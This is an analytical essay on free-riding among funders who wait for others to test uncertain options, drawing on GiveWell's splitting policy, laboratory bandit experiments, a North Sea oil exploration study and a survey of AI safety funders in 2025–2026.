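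The effect is weaker if some unmet needs disappear before anyone can pay for them. Let x be the fraction that disappears each year. In the blog's example, the eventual effect of a gift, as a fraction of its size, works out as

2x/(1 + x).

A $100 gift adds about $18 if a tenth of the unmet needs disappear each year, $40 if a quarter do, and $67 if half do. The large donor's share also grows over time. If a charity needs another $100 million every year, a donor that pays for half the total gap will give $50 million in the first year, $75 million in the second, and eventually close to $100 million a year, provided that unmet needs last long enough and nobody else gives.

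GiveWell partly anticipated this in 2014. It acknowledged that a gift might lead Good Ventures to give less the following year, but called the link very indirect and rough because charities' situations change so much from year to year. That may be true for some charities, but under the formula, the problem becomes small only if needs disappear quickly. Even when half of them disappear each year, the large donor offsets a third of the gift. A reader of the blog pointed out an opposite effect, that early money may help a young charity grow and so increase the amount it can use later, and the author agreed.

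The blog suggested that the large donor could pay for half of only the new gap each year, or estimate the offset and correct for it, for instance with matching. Ali had suggested a compromise: Good Ventures would first pay half, wait for individuals to give, and then pay for perhaps half of what was left. Under that plan, a dollar from an individual would reduce the second grant by 50 cents, the same offset as one round of carry-over, but donors would know about it in advance.

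### What became of splitting

Good Ventures stopped using the policy for GiveWell's recommended charities in 2016. With the Open Philanthropy Project, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, it began to set a budget for these charities based on its own total giving and priorities rather than on the charities' funding gaps. So an individual's gift shouldn't reduce the total that Good Ventures gives them, though it could still affect how Good Ventures divides that total.

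The change came mainly because Karnofsky had revised his view of what the money could do if Good Ventures kept it, not because of the criticism of splitting. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) guessed, very tentatively, that the last dollar Good Ventures eventually spent would do more good than a dollar given to GiveWell's charities that year. That would have been a reason to give the charities much less, but he recommended $50 million because he wanted to avoid sudden changes based on an unstable opinion.

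Karnofsky still favoured splitting as the default for the hardest coordination problems, and still didn't want Good Ventures to fill every gap it found, because other donors might learn to stay away. But in deciding how much to recommend for GiveWell's charities that year, he had spent nearly all his time on coordination with other donors. He thought this was a mistake, and wished he had spent more of that time on what the money could achieve elsewhere.

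## Do people and firms really free-ride on others' tests?

Researchers can rarely tell from grant records whether a donor was waiting for others, because they can't observe what the donor would have done with no one else to rely on. An experiment can provide this comparison by giving some people a partner they can learn from and others a partner whose results are useless to them.

The comparison is necessary because people often explore too little even when they act alone. Hudja and Woods had people play the lone funder in Keller and colleagues' model and found that they tended to explore less than the theory predicts.

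### Linked and unlinked options

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein recruited 100 people at a university in Sydney to play six games each, in groups of two or three. Players could switch at any moment between a safe option, which paid 10 points a second, and a risky one, which they knew was equally likely to be good or bad. A good risky option paid 2,500 points at random moments, about once every 100 seconds, or 25 points a second on average, while a bad one paid nothing. Each game ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average, which discouraged delay as a discount rate would.

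Half the groups had linked risky options, which were either good for everyone or bad for everyone. In the other half, chance determined separately for each player whether the risky option was good. Those players could also see their partners' choices and results, but couldn't learn anything about their own option from them.

With these numbers, a lone player should stop exploring when its belief falls to 23%. A linked pair maximising its joint return would continue until 10%, and a group of three until 5%. Between 23% and about 35%, every Markov equilibrium has at least one player waiting while another explores. In the best equilibrium, which is not Markov, everyone explores until the belief falls to 23%. Above about 36%, exploring is a player's best choice whatever the others do.

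| Belief | Pairs, linked | Pairs, unlinked | Threes, linked | Threes, unlinked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 36% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 23% to about 35% | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Below 23% | 0.51 | 0.66 to 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

*Average share of their time that players spent on the risky option before a breakthrough. The last row covers only the games in which beliefs fell far enough: two for pairs and one for threes.*

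In the middle range, where the theory predicts free-riding, linking the options cut exploration from 0.78 to 0.51. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance. For pairs, 0.51 is also very close to the Markov prediction of 0.5, in which one player explores and the other waits. The agreement may be partly luck, since unlinked players explored at only 0.78 when the prediction was 1.

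Free-riding slowed each player down, but it didn't make a group slower than one person. In the middle range, a linked pair explored at a combined rate of 1.01 and a group of three at 1.53, compared with 0.78 for one unlinked player. The most pessimistic result in Keller and colleagues' model, that four funders together explore more slowly than one, requires players to divide their budgets between options, whereas players in this experiment had to choose one or the other.

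### Was it really free-riding?

Linking also reduced exploration at beliefs above 36%, where no player gains by waiting. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that players may have meant to hold back at lower beliefs and misjudged when to start. If so, people start to free-ride earlier than the theory predicts. But players who overreacted to their partners' failures would have behaved the same way without intending to free-ride. This is hard to rule out because the screens didn't show the current belief.

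A stricter test is whether linking reduced exploration more in the middle range than above it. For pairs, the averages in the table imply a drop of 27 percentage points in the middle range and 22 points above it, a statistically significant difference. For groups of three, the drops were 27 and 30 points, so the test does not support strategic waiting. Even for pairs, only a small part of the drop is specific to the middle range and so distinguishes strategic waiting from a general reluctance to explore.

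The model's firmest prediction, that exploration stops at the lone player's cut-off, did worst. Unlinked players should have stopped completely below 23%, but they still spent about two thirds to three quarters of their time exploring. Brütt reports a similar result from a working paper by Kwon (2020), in which groups continued at more pessimistic beliefs than the theory allows. Kwon's groups produced more information than individuals did. In Hoelzemann and Klein's games, linked players explored less than unlinked ones even at these low beliefs, so there was no sign of an encouragement effect. (The model they tested doesn't predict one.)

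### Taking turns

Players with linked options clearly paid attention to each other. Hoelzemann and Klein tracked players' eyes and found that 61% of glances in linked pairs were at the player's own results, compared with 87% in unlinked pairs. Linked players also earned more than unlinked players, averaging 1,236 points against 1,031 in pairs and 1,420 against 981 in groups of three, although the evidence for pairs is weaker. Free-riding therefore offset only part of the benefit of shared information.

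Linked players didn't follow the best equilibrium, in which all players explore together and then stop together. In linked pairs, exactly one player was exploring 63% of the time before a breakthrough, compared with 20% in unlinked pairs. For groups of three, the figures were 50% and 8%. Players in linked pairs switched options about three times a game, and those in unlinked pairs less than once. About 80% of unlinked players never resumed exploring once they had stopped, compared with only about 30% of linked players.

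This looks like the Markov equilibria in which players swap the roles of pioneer and free-rider. Hoelzemann and Klein find it puzzling, because exploring together is simpler and more profitable. They conjecture that people like taking turns.

Another possible reason is that the players had little to gain from coordinating better. In a pair, the best equilibrium was worth about 10 points more per player than a Markov equilibrium, out of an expected total of about 1,700. Each player was paid for one randomly chosen game, at one Australian dollar per 100 points, so the difference was about 10 cents. Even full cooperation would have earned each player in a pair only about 94 cents more than playing alone. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would find the best arrangement if they had more to gain from it.

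### When a breakthrough pays both partners

In Brütt's experiment, visible effort led people to work harder, which seems to point the other way. The 384 students played 30 rounds online with changing partners. In each round, a project had a 50% chance of being good. Each partner chose an effort level from 0% to 100% in the first stage, and chose again in a second stage if there was no breakthrough. Full effort cost €2 and half effort cost 50 cents. On a joint project, the chance that a good project succeeded in a given stage equalled the partners' average effort. A breakthrough paid each partner €13, whether they shared a project or worked on separate ones.

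| | First stage, predicted | First stage, actual | Second stage, predicted | Second stage, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project, effort hidden | 34% | 61% | 65% | 34% |
| Joint project, effort visible | 10% | 71% | 77% | 27% |
| Separate projects, effort hidden | 47% | 50% | 61% | 39% |
| Separate projects, effort visible | 50% | 57% | 61% | 39% |

*Average effort, as a share of the maximum.*

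On joint projects, first-stage effort was far higher than predicted. The effect of visibility was just short of statistical significance on joint projects alone, but it was significant across joint and separate projects combined.

Brütt concludes that teams largely overcome free-riding, but effort in the second stage was much lower than predicted. If we treat every participant as average, a good joint project had a 74% chance of succeeding by the end when effort was hidden and 79% when it was visible. With the predicted efforts, the chances would have been 77% and 79%. So the students explored with more intensity, in the terms of the earlier models, and found good projects sooner than the theory predicts, but only about as often.

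Some of the early effort may also have come from short-sightedness. A participant who cared only about their own first-stage earnings would choose 81% on a joint project and about 68% on separate projects, where effort is worth less because a second breakthrough adds nothing. That gap of about 14 points is close to the actual gaps of 11 and 14 points. Short-sightedness could therefore explain why people worked harder on joint projects, even if they felt no team spirit.

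Short-sightedness can't explain why visibility mattered, since a short-sighted participant would choose the same effort whether or not anyone could see it. Brütt's explanation, that participants lead by example, fits better. Effort varied less within groups whose members could see each other's effort, and participants who had seen partners work hard in earlier rounds worked harder later. But they didn't reward a partner's effort within the same round, so direct reciprocity doesn't seem to be the reason.

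### Why the experiments disagree

Sharing the same uncertain option lowered exploration in Hoelzemann and Klein's Sydney experiment and raised it in Brütt's Amsterdam experiment. The most obvious difference is that a breakthrough always paid both partners in Brütt's games, while in Hoelzemann and Klein's it paid only the player who made it and gave the others information. In theory, a shared reward adds a second reason to free-ride, but it may also make people think of themselves as a team.

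An earlier experiment by Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2016) gives this explanation some support. As Hoelzemann and Klein describe it, pairs played for two periods, and both players knew that one of them had less to lose by exploring, so it was clear who should go first. The format was close to Brütt's, but players shared only information. According to Brütt, the players explored less than predicted. But the experimenters hadn't told them the odds that the risky option was good, so some may have avoided it because they disliked unknown odds.

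It was also cheaper to start making an effort in Brütt's experiment. The first 10% cost 2 cents, so even a selfish participant had little reason to do nothing, whereas exploring in Sydney always meant giving up the whole safe return. Brütt's participants also had only one chance to wait before the final stage, while Hoelzemann and Klein's could wait from second to second and watch what happened.

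*Exploration in Teams and the Encouragement Effect* (Von Essen, Huysentruyt and Miettinen, 2020) reports an experiment on teams that search through many possibilities instead of testing a single one. Brütt explains that one member's search can encourage another's in such teams, because a breakthrough becomes more likely as the team examines more projects. According to Brütt, both concern for others and imperfect reasoning influenced how much the participants explored.

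Neither of the two main experiments varied whether partners shared the reward, so comparing them can't show how much of their disagreement reward sharing explains. A foundation that wants a problem solved, no matter who solves it, is closer to Brütt's participants in this respect. But it can watch other funders for years before deciding, which is closer to the games in Sydney.

### Waiting for a neighbour to drill

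Oil companies face a similar choice with far more at stake. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024), a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, examines exploration in the northern part of the UK's North Sea from 1964 to 1990. Its records show where each exploration well was, which company drilled it and whether it found oil.

The government licensed the area in blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres, and neighbouring blocks often belonged to different companies. Oil deposits cluster, so the result of a well on one block helps predict whether drilling on the next will succeed. Hodgson estimates a correlation of 0.47 between the chances of success on adjacent blocks. Companies also had plenty of room to delay drilling. Licences typically required at most one exploration well per block in the first four to six years, but companies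 drilled about ten on average before developing a block.

Hodgson finds signs that companies learned from each other and that this affected when they drilled. They became more likely to drill near another company's well after it succeeded and less likely after it failed, although they reacted only 20% to 50% as strongly as to their own results. They were also less likely to explore a block when other companies held more of the blocks around it.

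That last pattern could also arise if companies collected licences in the areas they thought most promising. To check this, Hodgson looked at what happened after the government issued new licences. Companies explored less when more of the new licences nearby went to others, even after allowing for the licences they held themselves. A better test would also account for the licences each company had applied for, but those data aren't available. Hodgson also cites Hendricks and Porter (1996), who found that exploration in the Gulf of Mexico rose sharply as licences neared expiry, as one would expect if companies had been waiting and the deadline ended their reason to wait.

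### How much did waiting cost?

A company may delay drilling because wells are expensive, the prospects are poor or oil prices may rise. To separate these reasons from free-riding, Hodgson built a model in which each company decides every month whether to drill, given its costs, its beliefs about each block and the oil price.

Hodgson also has to estimate how often companies saw each other's results, since well data were officially confidential for about five years. The estimate comes from the companies' behaviour. Suppose a company is 10 percentage points more likely to drill after its own success than after its own failure, but only 6.4 points more likely after a rival's success than after a rival's failure. If it reacts to the rivals' results it sees as strongly as to its own, and not at all to the rest, it must be seeing 64% of them. Hodgson's estimate is 64%, so a lot of information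 leaked out early.

Hodgson then simulated the same companies with the same licences and costs, but made them believe that no other company would ever drill again and that no confidential result would ever be released. They still learned from rivals' results when these arrived, but had no reason to wait for them. In a second simulation, companies saw all results immediately but otherwise behaved as before. In a third, they shared everything and maximised the industry's joint profit, which corresponds to the efficient benchmark.

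| Simulation | Exploration wells | Blocks developed | Surplus | Discounted surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated behaviour | 1,554 | 34 | 42.4 | 5.4 |
| No reason to wait | 1,675 | 56 | 64.5 | 9.3 |
| All results visible, same behaviour | 1,574 | 39 | 52.3 | 7.0 |
| Joint profit maximised | 2,202 | 89 | 81.6 | 13.0 |

*Surplus is oil revenue less the costs of exploration and development, in billions of 2015 dollars. The last column discounts it to 1964 at about 10% a year.*

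Removing the incentive to wait brings exploration forward by about a year and a half and raises the industry's surplus by 52%. Perfect information flow raises surplus by about 24%, mainly because companies drill fewer wells in unproductive areas. With discounting, the gains rise to 73% and 30% because oil produced sooner is worth more.

The 52% probably overstates the permanent loss. The simulations end in 1990, so a block that waiting delayed until, say, 1995 counts as never developed. A regulator also could not achieve the full gain, because it depends on companies holding a false belief about their rivals. The 52% is best read as an estimate of what waiting cost the industry over those 26 years.

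Hodgson also simulated companies that expected oil prices to stay constant, and concluded that waiting for better prices cost much less than free-riding. The size of this effect is uncertain because the results table gives the same figures, probably by mistake, for an unrelated simulation about the location of licences.

That other simulation gave each company blocks that were closer together, without changing how many it had. Hodgson reports that this raised discounted surplus by 4%. A company with neighbouring blocks keeps more of the benefit of its own wells, much as a large funder does in the model with unequal budgets.

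### How long should results stay secret?

If companies must publish well data immediately, they learn faster and avoid drilling where a rival has already found nothing, but they also have more reason to let the rival drill first. A long period of confidentiality has the opposite effects. Researchers studying oil exploration, going back to the theoretical work of Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), therefore have to consider both under-drilling, when companies wait for each other's results, and over-drilling, when they can't see those results.

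Hodgson estimates each effect separately. Removing the five-year confidential period would reduce the number of exploration wells by about 2.5%, because companies would wait more. It would also increase the number of blocks developed per well by 11.6%, because companies would choose better places to drill. Free-riding changes less than one might expect because companies already see most results before the period ends.

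In the simulations that combine the two effects, publishing immediately raises discounted surplus by 28% compared with the existing five-year rule, which the government and the oil companies negotiated. Waiting seven and a half years to publish also raises surplus, but by less, and waiting ten years is worse than waiting seven and a half.

Another of Hodgson's results casts doubt on this ranking. When companies share all results and adjust their drilling accordingly, discounted surplus falls from $5.4 billion to $4.7 billion in the main results table. This seems to be nearly the same policy as a confidential period of zero, for which Hodgson reports $6.9 billion, and he doesn't reconcile the two figures in the main text. The evidence that publication has both benefits and drawbacks is therefore stronger than the evidence about which are larger.

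Companies could have sold each other their results, but mostly didn't. Hodgson suggests this was because the data could help a company win future licences, and because buyers and sellers knew different things about what the data were worth. Foundations don't compete for drilling rights, so at least the first reason is weaker for them.

### Evidence closer to research

Whether a particular piece of seabed contains oil is a narrower question than whether a research agenda works. Studies of fracking are a little closer to the research case, because the companies are uncertain about technique. Hodgson cites Steck (2018), who found substantial free-riding among companies that were unsure which mix of inputs to use. Covert (2015) found that companies didn't actively experiment with fracking technology when the best mix was uncertain. That result alone isn't evidence of free-riding, since people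 in laboratory experiments often undervalue information even when they have nobody to learn from.

Hodgson expects the same trade-off to arise in decisions about releasing clinical trial data and in the conditions attached to public research funding, but the oil estimates don't measure how large it would be there. A drug company that succeeds first may get a patent, which is a strong reason not to wait. A company that delays a trial may be waiting for a rival's results, or it may think the rival has already won.

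Repeating Hodgson's analysis for research funders would require records of when each funder learned of each result, and enough similar grants to compare how funders react to results from their own projects and from other people's. Hodgson had data on 628 blocks and 26 years of drilling. A field with a handful of funders and a few agendas has far fewer decisions to compare, and no outcome as clear as whether a well finds oil.

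### From students and oil companies to grantmakers

Oil companies and students in experiments keep what they earn. Hoelzemann and Klein argue that their results are evidence against players caring about each other's earnings, because players who cared would have explored more when their options were linked. The drop from 0.78 to 0.51 therefore probably overstates free-riding among funders who share a goal, though it may be more realistic for funders who care mostly about their own programmes.

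An oil company can also wait more safely than a funder can. Its licence keeps rivals off the block for years, and the oil stays where it is. A foundation has no such claim on a research agenda, and the few people able to work on it may take other jobs if nobody funds them. Waiting is also less useful to a funder, because it may get only an ambiguous paper, while an oil company can expect a fairly clear result from its neighbour's well.

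Professional grantmakers can also talk to each other, and this may matter more than their expertise. Hoelzemann and Klein describe an experiment by Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2014) on a public good of known quality. People contributed more when they could adjust their contributions continuously instead of at fixed intervals, but only if they could also communicate freely. Foundations can talk whenever they like, but they can't adjust their contributions continuously because their grant rounds are months apart.

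## Do AI safety funders wait for each other?

There seems to be no study of AI safety funders comparable to Hodgson's study of oil companies. But many AI safety grants are public, and several funders have explained how they choose what to fund. This is enough to check whether the conditions for free-riding hold, and to see what funders think stops them from testing more agendas.

### Who pays for AI safety research?

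Outside the AI laboratories, the list of large funders is short. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, gives figures for 13. (Manifund is one of the 13. It runs a website where researchers post proposals and donors choose between them.)

| Funder | Who is behind it | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
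| OpenAI Foundation | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors whom it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | Not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz | 0 | 45 |
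| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | Various | 7 | 33 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

*Millions of dollars. The smaller funders are BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund.*

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the expected total for 2026. Its share falls even though its giving more than doubles, because the rest of the field grows faster.

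These shares are rough. Manifund describes many of its numbers as best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice, as when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot gives to researchers. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area. The Longview figure comes from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, about $29 million of SFF's $34 million went to AI that year.

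The largest number is uncertain too. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's public lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Using that figure would lower Coefficient's share to 69%. Forecasts have also changed quickly. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. By September, Coefficient was on track for more than $1 billion, having committed $352 million in August alone.

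One organisation still directs more than half the money. In the earlier example, giving one funder three of the four budgets removed most of the loss from free-riding. So the field as a whole looks less vulnerable to free-riding than one with a dozen equal funders would be.

### Could several funders pay for the same test?

Several funders could pay for a small test of a new idea, such as a few months' work. The Transformative AI Fund typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, and BlueDot gives up to $200,000. SFF has around 40 people, called Speculators, who can each approve fast grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. The larger funders could also pay for a test of this size.

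Far fewer funders could back a large test. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is about two and a half times what SFF expects to distribute in its entire 2026 main round. Macroscopic's largest grants are about $15 million. Judging by their budgets, only three or four of the 13 funders could support a project of Resolution's size without partners.

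Funders can only wait for each other to test an agenda if they know about it. Six of the 13 funders accept general applications. On Manifund's figures, those six will give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. The others mostly look for projects themselves or invite proposals on particular topics, as Coefficient does. So only a few of the potential funders for an unusual agenda may ever read the researcher's proposal.

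Their interests also overlap only partly. Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe, Schmidt Sciences on academic research, and Macroscopic on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. For most agendas, the relevant number of funders is probably closer to two or four than to 13.

### Do they see each other's results?

Funders can see many of each other's grants, but public records have large gaps. Coefficient's public database omits the grant to Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. AISTOF has made more than 150 grants since 2023 without publishing a full list. Manifund estimates the grants' total value at $47 million but can itemise only 9% of it.

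Longview deliberately keeps some of its results private. It explains in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it sends reports on its private funds to donors but not to the public, which lets those funds support riskier or confidential projects. Other funders would have the most to learn from these projects.

Much of this information probably reaches other funders anyway. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on an advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. The former head of that programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Coefficient advises more than 20 individual donors and offers to help them evaluate projects. Hodgson estimated that companies in the North Sea saw 64% of their rivals' results while the results were officially confidential. Funders who share advisers and aren't competing for anything may well see more.

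A funder can learn from another funder's grant only if it can interpret the result, which may not be clear for years. Coefficient Giving made its first grant to MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, in 2019. The grant was for $250,000, and MATS was then a side project run by students, with five fellows in its first group. It now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Another funder looking at those first five fellows would have learned very little about whether to support the programme. Training programmes are also easier to judge than research agendas, because a funder can at least check where the graduates work.

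### What hard-to-read results do to free-riding

Poor information can reduce free-riding. In the example of two funders and one test, when their belief was 50%, each funder hoped the other would run the test, and 64% of the time neither ran it.

Now suppose the funder that runs the test always understands the result, while the other can use it only half the time. Waiting is now worth half as much, so each funder tests with a probability of 40% instead of 20%. The chance that neither tests falls to 36%. If the other funder could use the result only one time in five, neither funder would gain anything by waiting, and both would test.

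At a belief of 30%, where neither funder is willing to pay for the test, unreadable results also reduce what the pair loses by not testing. The test brings them a joint profit of 0.5 if the other funder can always use the result, but only 0.125 if the other funder can use it half the time. Below one time in three, the test isn't worth running even for the two of them together, so an agenda like that may go untested without anyone free-riding.

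Slowness has a different effect because many people in the field think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and a funder that believes this doesn't have a decade to watch another funder's grantee. Suppose the four funders in the running example thought that each year brought a 22% chance of further research coming too late to matter. This would be equivalent to raising their discount rate from 5% to 30%. If they decided separately, they would stop exploring at a belief of 23% instead of 9.1%, after 1.8 funder-years. If they decided jointly, they would stop at 12%, after 5.7 funder-years.

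So urgency makes both waiting and exploring less attractive, and a gap remains between what funders do separately and what they would do jointly. The model also requires funders to spend their whole budgets every year. Real funders can save, but urgency gives them a reason not to. Coefficient argues that money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

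### Who would rather that somebody else paid?

Two funders who agree on the best agenda can still each want the other to pay for it if they would spend the leftover money differently. AI safety funders have different second choices. Tallinn wants to restrict AI through measures such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Macroscopic also gives to animal welfare, and Schmidt Sciences pays for research that speeds up AI as well as research on its safety. Coefficient supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety.

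The answer depends on how much each funder values the others' second choices. Coefficient Giving gives a rough figure for this in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It estimates that it can usually point outside donors to projects two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, spends on AI safety. One reason is that Good Ventures is unwilling to fund some good projects.

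Suppose that Good Ventures and one of these donors could both pay for a shared agenda. Coefficient estimates that a dollar left with the donor does two to five times as much good as a dollar left with Good Ventures. Coefficient should therefore want Good Ventures to pay for the agenda, which is the reverse of free-riding. But Coefficient made this estimate while appealing for new donors, and the estimate concerns donors who take its advice. It may expect a spare dollar to do much less good with Tallinn or Macroscopic.

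Smaller funders also have reasons to leave shared agendas to Coefficient: it has more money, and they can then support what it won't. In a comment on *EA Funds organisational update*, a reader said they understood that anyone with money from Open Philanthropy was by default ineligible for the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker that has since closed. If that was right, the smaller fund had a policy of leaving those grantees to the larger one.

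When both sides agree that the large funder should pay, nobody needs to wait, but the large funder may never get round to it. If everyone regards an agenda as Coefficient's sort of project and nobody at Coefficient has had time to read about it, the agenda can go untested even though no funder is trying to save money at another's expense.

### Too few grantmakers

That danger is real if Coefficient Giving is right that staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. Manifund estimates that the 13 funders have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, including operations and communications. Each staff member would have to handle about $13 million in 2026. AISTOF has roughly one person for an expected $40 million.

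Coefficient's recent behaviour fits this explanation better than it fits waiting, since a funder that hoped somebody else would pay would have little reason to approve grants quickly. Coefficient has cut the number of people who must approve a grant, so a typical grant needs only one active sign-off besides the investigator's. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation.

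Even when grantmakers are scarce, funders could still free-ride on each other's investigations. If money is plentiful, the main constraint on a test is the weeks an expert spends deciding whether a proposal makes sense. Once one funder has done this, others can fund the same team with less work. Each might therefore leave the checking to somebody else, even if it is willing to pay for the research.

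### Too few people to fund

Coefficient also believes there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It has launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new organisations, because in Coefficient Giving's view there are critical safety problems that no one owns. It has found that many of its best grants required it to recruit a founder before there was anything to fund. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, gives new grantmakers similar advice. Most of their value, he argues, will come from finding or creating outstanding projects, and much less from choosing between ordinary ones. (Stein-Perlman is one of the evaluators for Lightcone Commons.)

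A 2026 funding round for small projects, called grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications for a total of $1 million in grants. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them and the round funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it, though some may have found money elsewhere. The field seems to lack people who can lead large new organisations, rather than people who want $30,000 to try something.

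Funders may contribute to the lack of founders. A researcher in a well-paid job at an AI company is unlikely to leave it for an agenda that no funder has shown interest in. If all funders wait for a promising team to appear while the team waits for a funder to show interest, an outsider will see only that nobody applied.

### Similar judgements

Agendas may also go untested because every funder has considered them and thinks they are poor. This would be unsurprising, since the same people are involved in several funds. Moskovitz's money reaches researchers through Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons. The head of the Transformative AI Fund and one of its advisers are both evaluators for Lightcone Commons. According to the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and the growing attention to AI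 had not yet brought in much money from newly interested donors.

From outside, shared scepticism looks just like free-riding. If ten funders all put an agenda's chances at 3%, none of them will test it or see much value in another funder testing it. They could all be right, but they could also all be wrong for the same reason, and adding an eleventh funder who knows the same people and reads the same things wouldn't correct the mistake.

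There is some evidence that judgements differ. SFF divided its 2026 main round into three tracks with different priorities. It expected to give $2 million to $4 million through the Freedom track, which ended up with $31 million. The people who recommended those grants evidently valued the projects more highly than the organisers had expected, although a second rich funder in the round must also have helped.

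### One funder's limits

With so much money in one place, an agenda may go untested just because Coefficient Giving has overlooked it or can't support it. Coefficient says it was slow to act on its own view that AI progress was making technical safety research more worthwhile. It also says it finds outstanding projects that Good Ventures chooses not to fund. For example, some conservative groups working on AI policy may not be a good fit.

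Oliver Habryka, who later launched Lightcone Commons, has put the criticism more strongly. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises his belief that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could support, because projects had to be obviously low-risk. This is one critic's account of other people's motives. Things may also have changed since, because Moskovitz now helps fund Lightcone Commons.

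Constraints of this kind explain why Coefficient doesn't pay, but not why nobody else does. Free-riding is more plausible among the other funders. If Good Ventures has ruled out an agenda, the largest remaining funder is Longview, which accounted for about 11% of the listed money in 2025. In the running example, cutting the largest funder's share from 72% to 11% raises the belief at which exploration stops from about 4% to about 16%. The remaining funders are also closer in size, so it is less obvious which should go first.

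### Has anyone admitted to waiting?

Funders rarely announce that they are holding back a grant until another funder decides, so the clearest cases are conditional gifts. When Habryka announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026, Tallinn offered it $10 million if other funders also gave $10 million. The other gifts on the launch list came to about $14 million. Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million for a prize encouraging AI laboratories to inspect each other's security, and up to $5 million more that depends on contributions from other funders.

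These offers show that Tallinn didn't want to pay for everything alone. But he stated his terms publicly before the others had committed, which gave them a reason to join, whereas a free-rider would have kept quiet and hoped they would pay anyway.

Grantees can also cause a funder to wait. Many of Coefficient's strongest grantees want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their income, so that they don't depend on it. Coefficient Giving points out that this can create an implicit match, where a dollar from another funder allows Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. Good Ventures then holds its dollar back until the other funder gives. From outside, this would look like a rich foundation waiting for a poorer one to give first, even though Good Ventures would be happy to give immediately.

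Some grantees have also said in online discussions that a large funder reduced its grant by the amount a smaller one had given, which is known as funging. Not all of them minded. The large funder was responding to a gift that had already been made, so these accounts don't show that it had delayed its decision in the hope of one.

Some funders don't wait. BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in five days on average, and AISTOF exists to move quickly. Manifund's *Find funding fast* notes that some AI safety funders take months to decide while others take days, and stresses how much an early "yes" can matter to an applicant. It might matter because the applicant needs the money to pay rent, and also because other funders take it as a recommendation.

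### Copying is not free-riding

Funders sometimes treat each other's opinions as evidence. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman warns new grantmakers about the winner's curse. He writes that if you think a project is better than your peers do, that is a sign it isn't as good as you think. If several funders have looked at a project and only one wants to fund it, that funder has probably made the largest error in the project's favour.

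This advice is sensible, but it can leave a good agenda untested. Suppose that ten funders, none of them tempted to wait, consider an agenda one after another. Each starts out giving the agenda a 30% chance of being good, and will pay for a test if that probability rises above 40%. Each also forms its own impression of the proposal, which is favourable 70% of the time if the agenda is good and 30% if it is bad.

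With no other information, a funder with a favourable impression raises its belief to 50% and pays, while one with an unfavourable impression lowers its belief to 16% and refuses. Suppose the first funder refuses and the second has a favourable impression. The second infers that the first had an unfavourable one, so the two impressions cancel out, its belief returns to 30%, and it refuses too. The third learns nothing from the second's refusal, because the second would have refused whatever its impression. The third and every later funder are therefore in the same position as the second was, so if the first funder has an unfavourable impression, all ten refuse.

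| How the ten funders decide | A good agenda gets a test | A bad agenda gets a test |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees only the earlier decisions | 70% | 30% |
| Each decides without knowing about the others | Almost 100% | 97% |
| All compare impressions before anyone decides | 85% | 5% |

*Calculated from the numbers in the example.*

The second row shows why Stein-Perlman's warning is reasonable. If ten funders ignore each other, almost any agenda will appeal to at least one of them. But funders do much better if they tell each other what they thought of a proposal than if they infer it from who funded it.

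A free-rider and a copier may both decline to fund an agenda. The free-rider still thinks it is worth testing, so an offer to split the cost may persuade them. The copier has come to doubt the agenda because others turned it down, and needs to know why they did.
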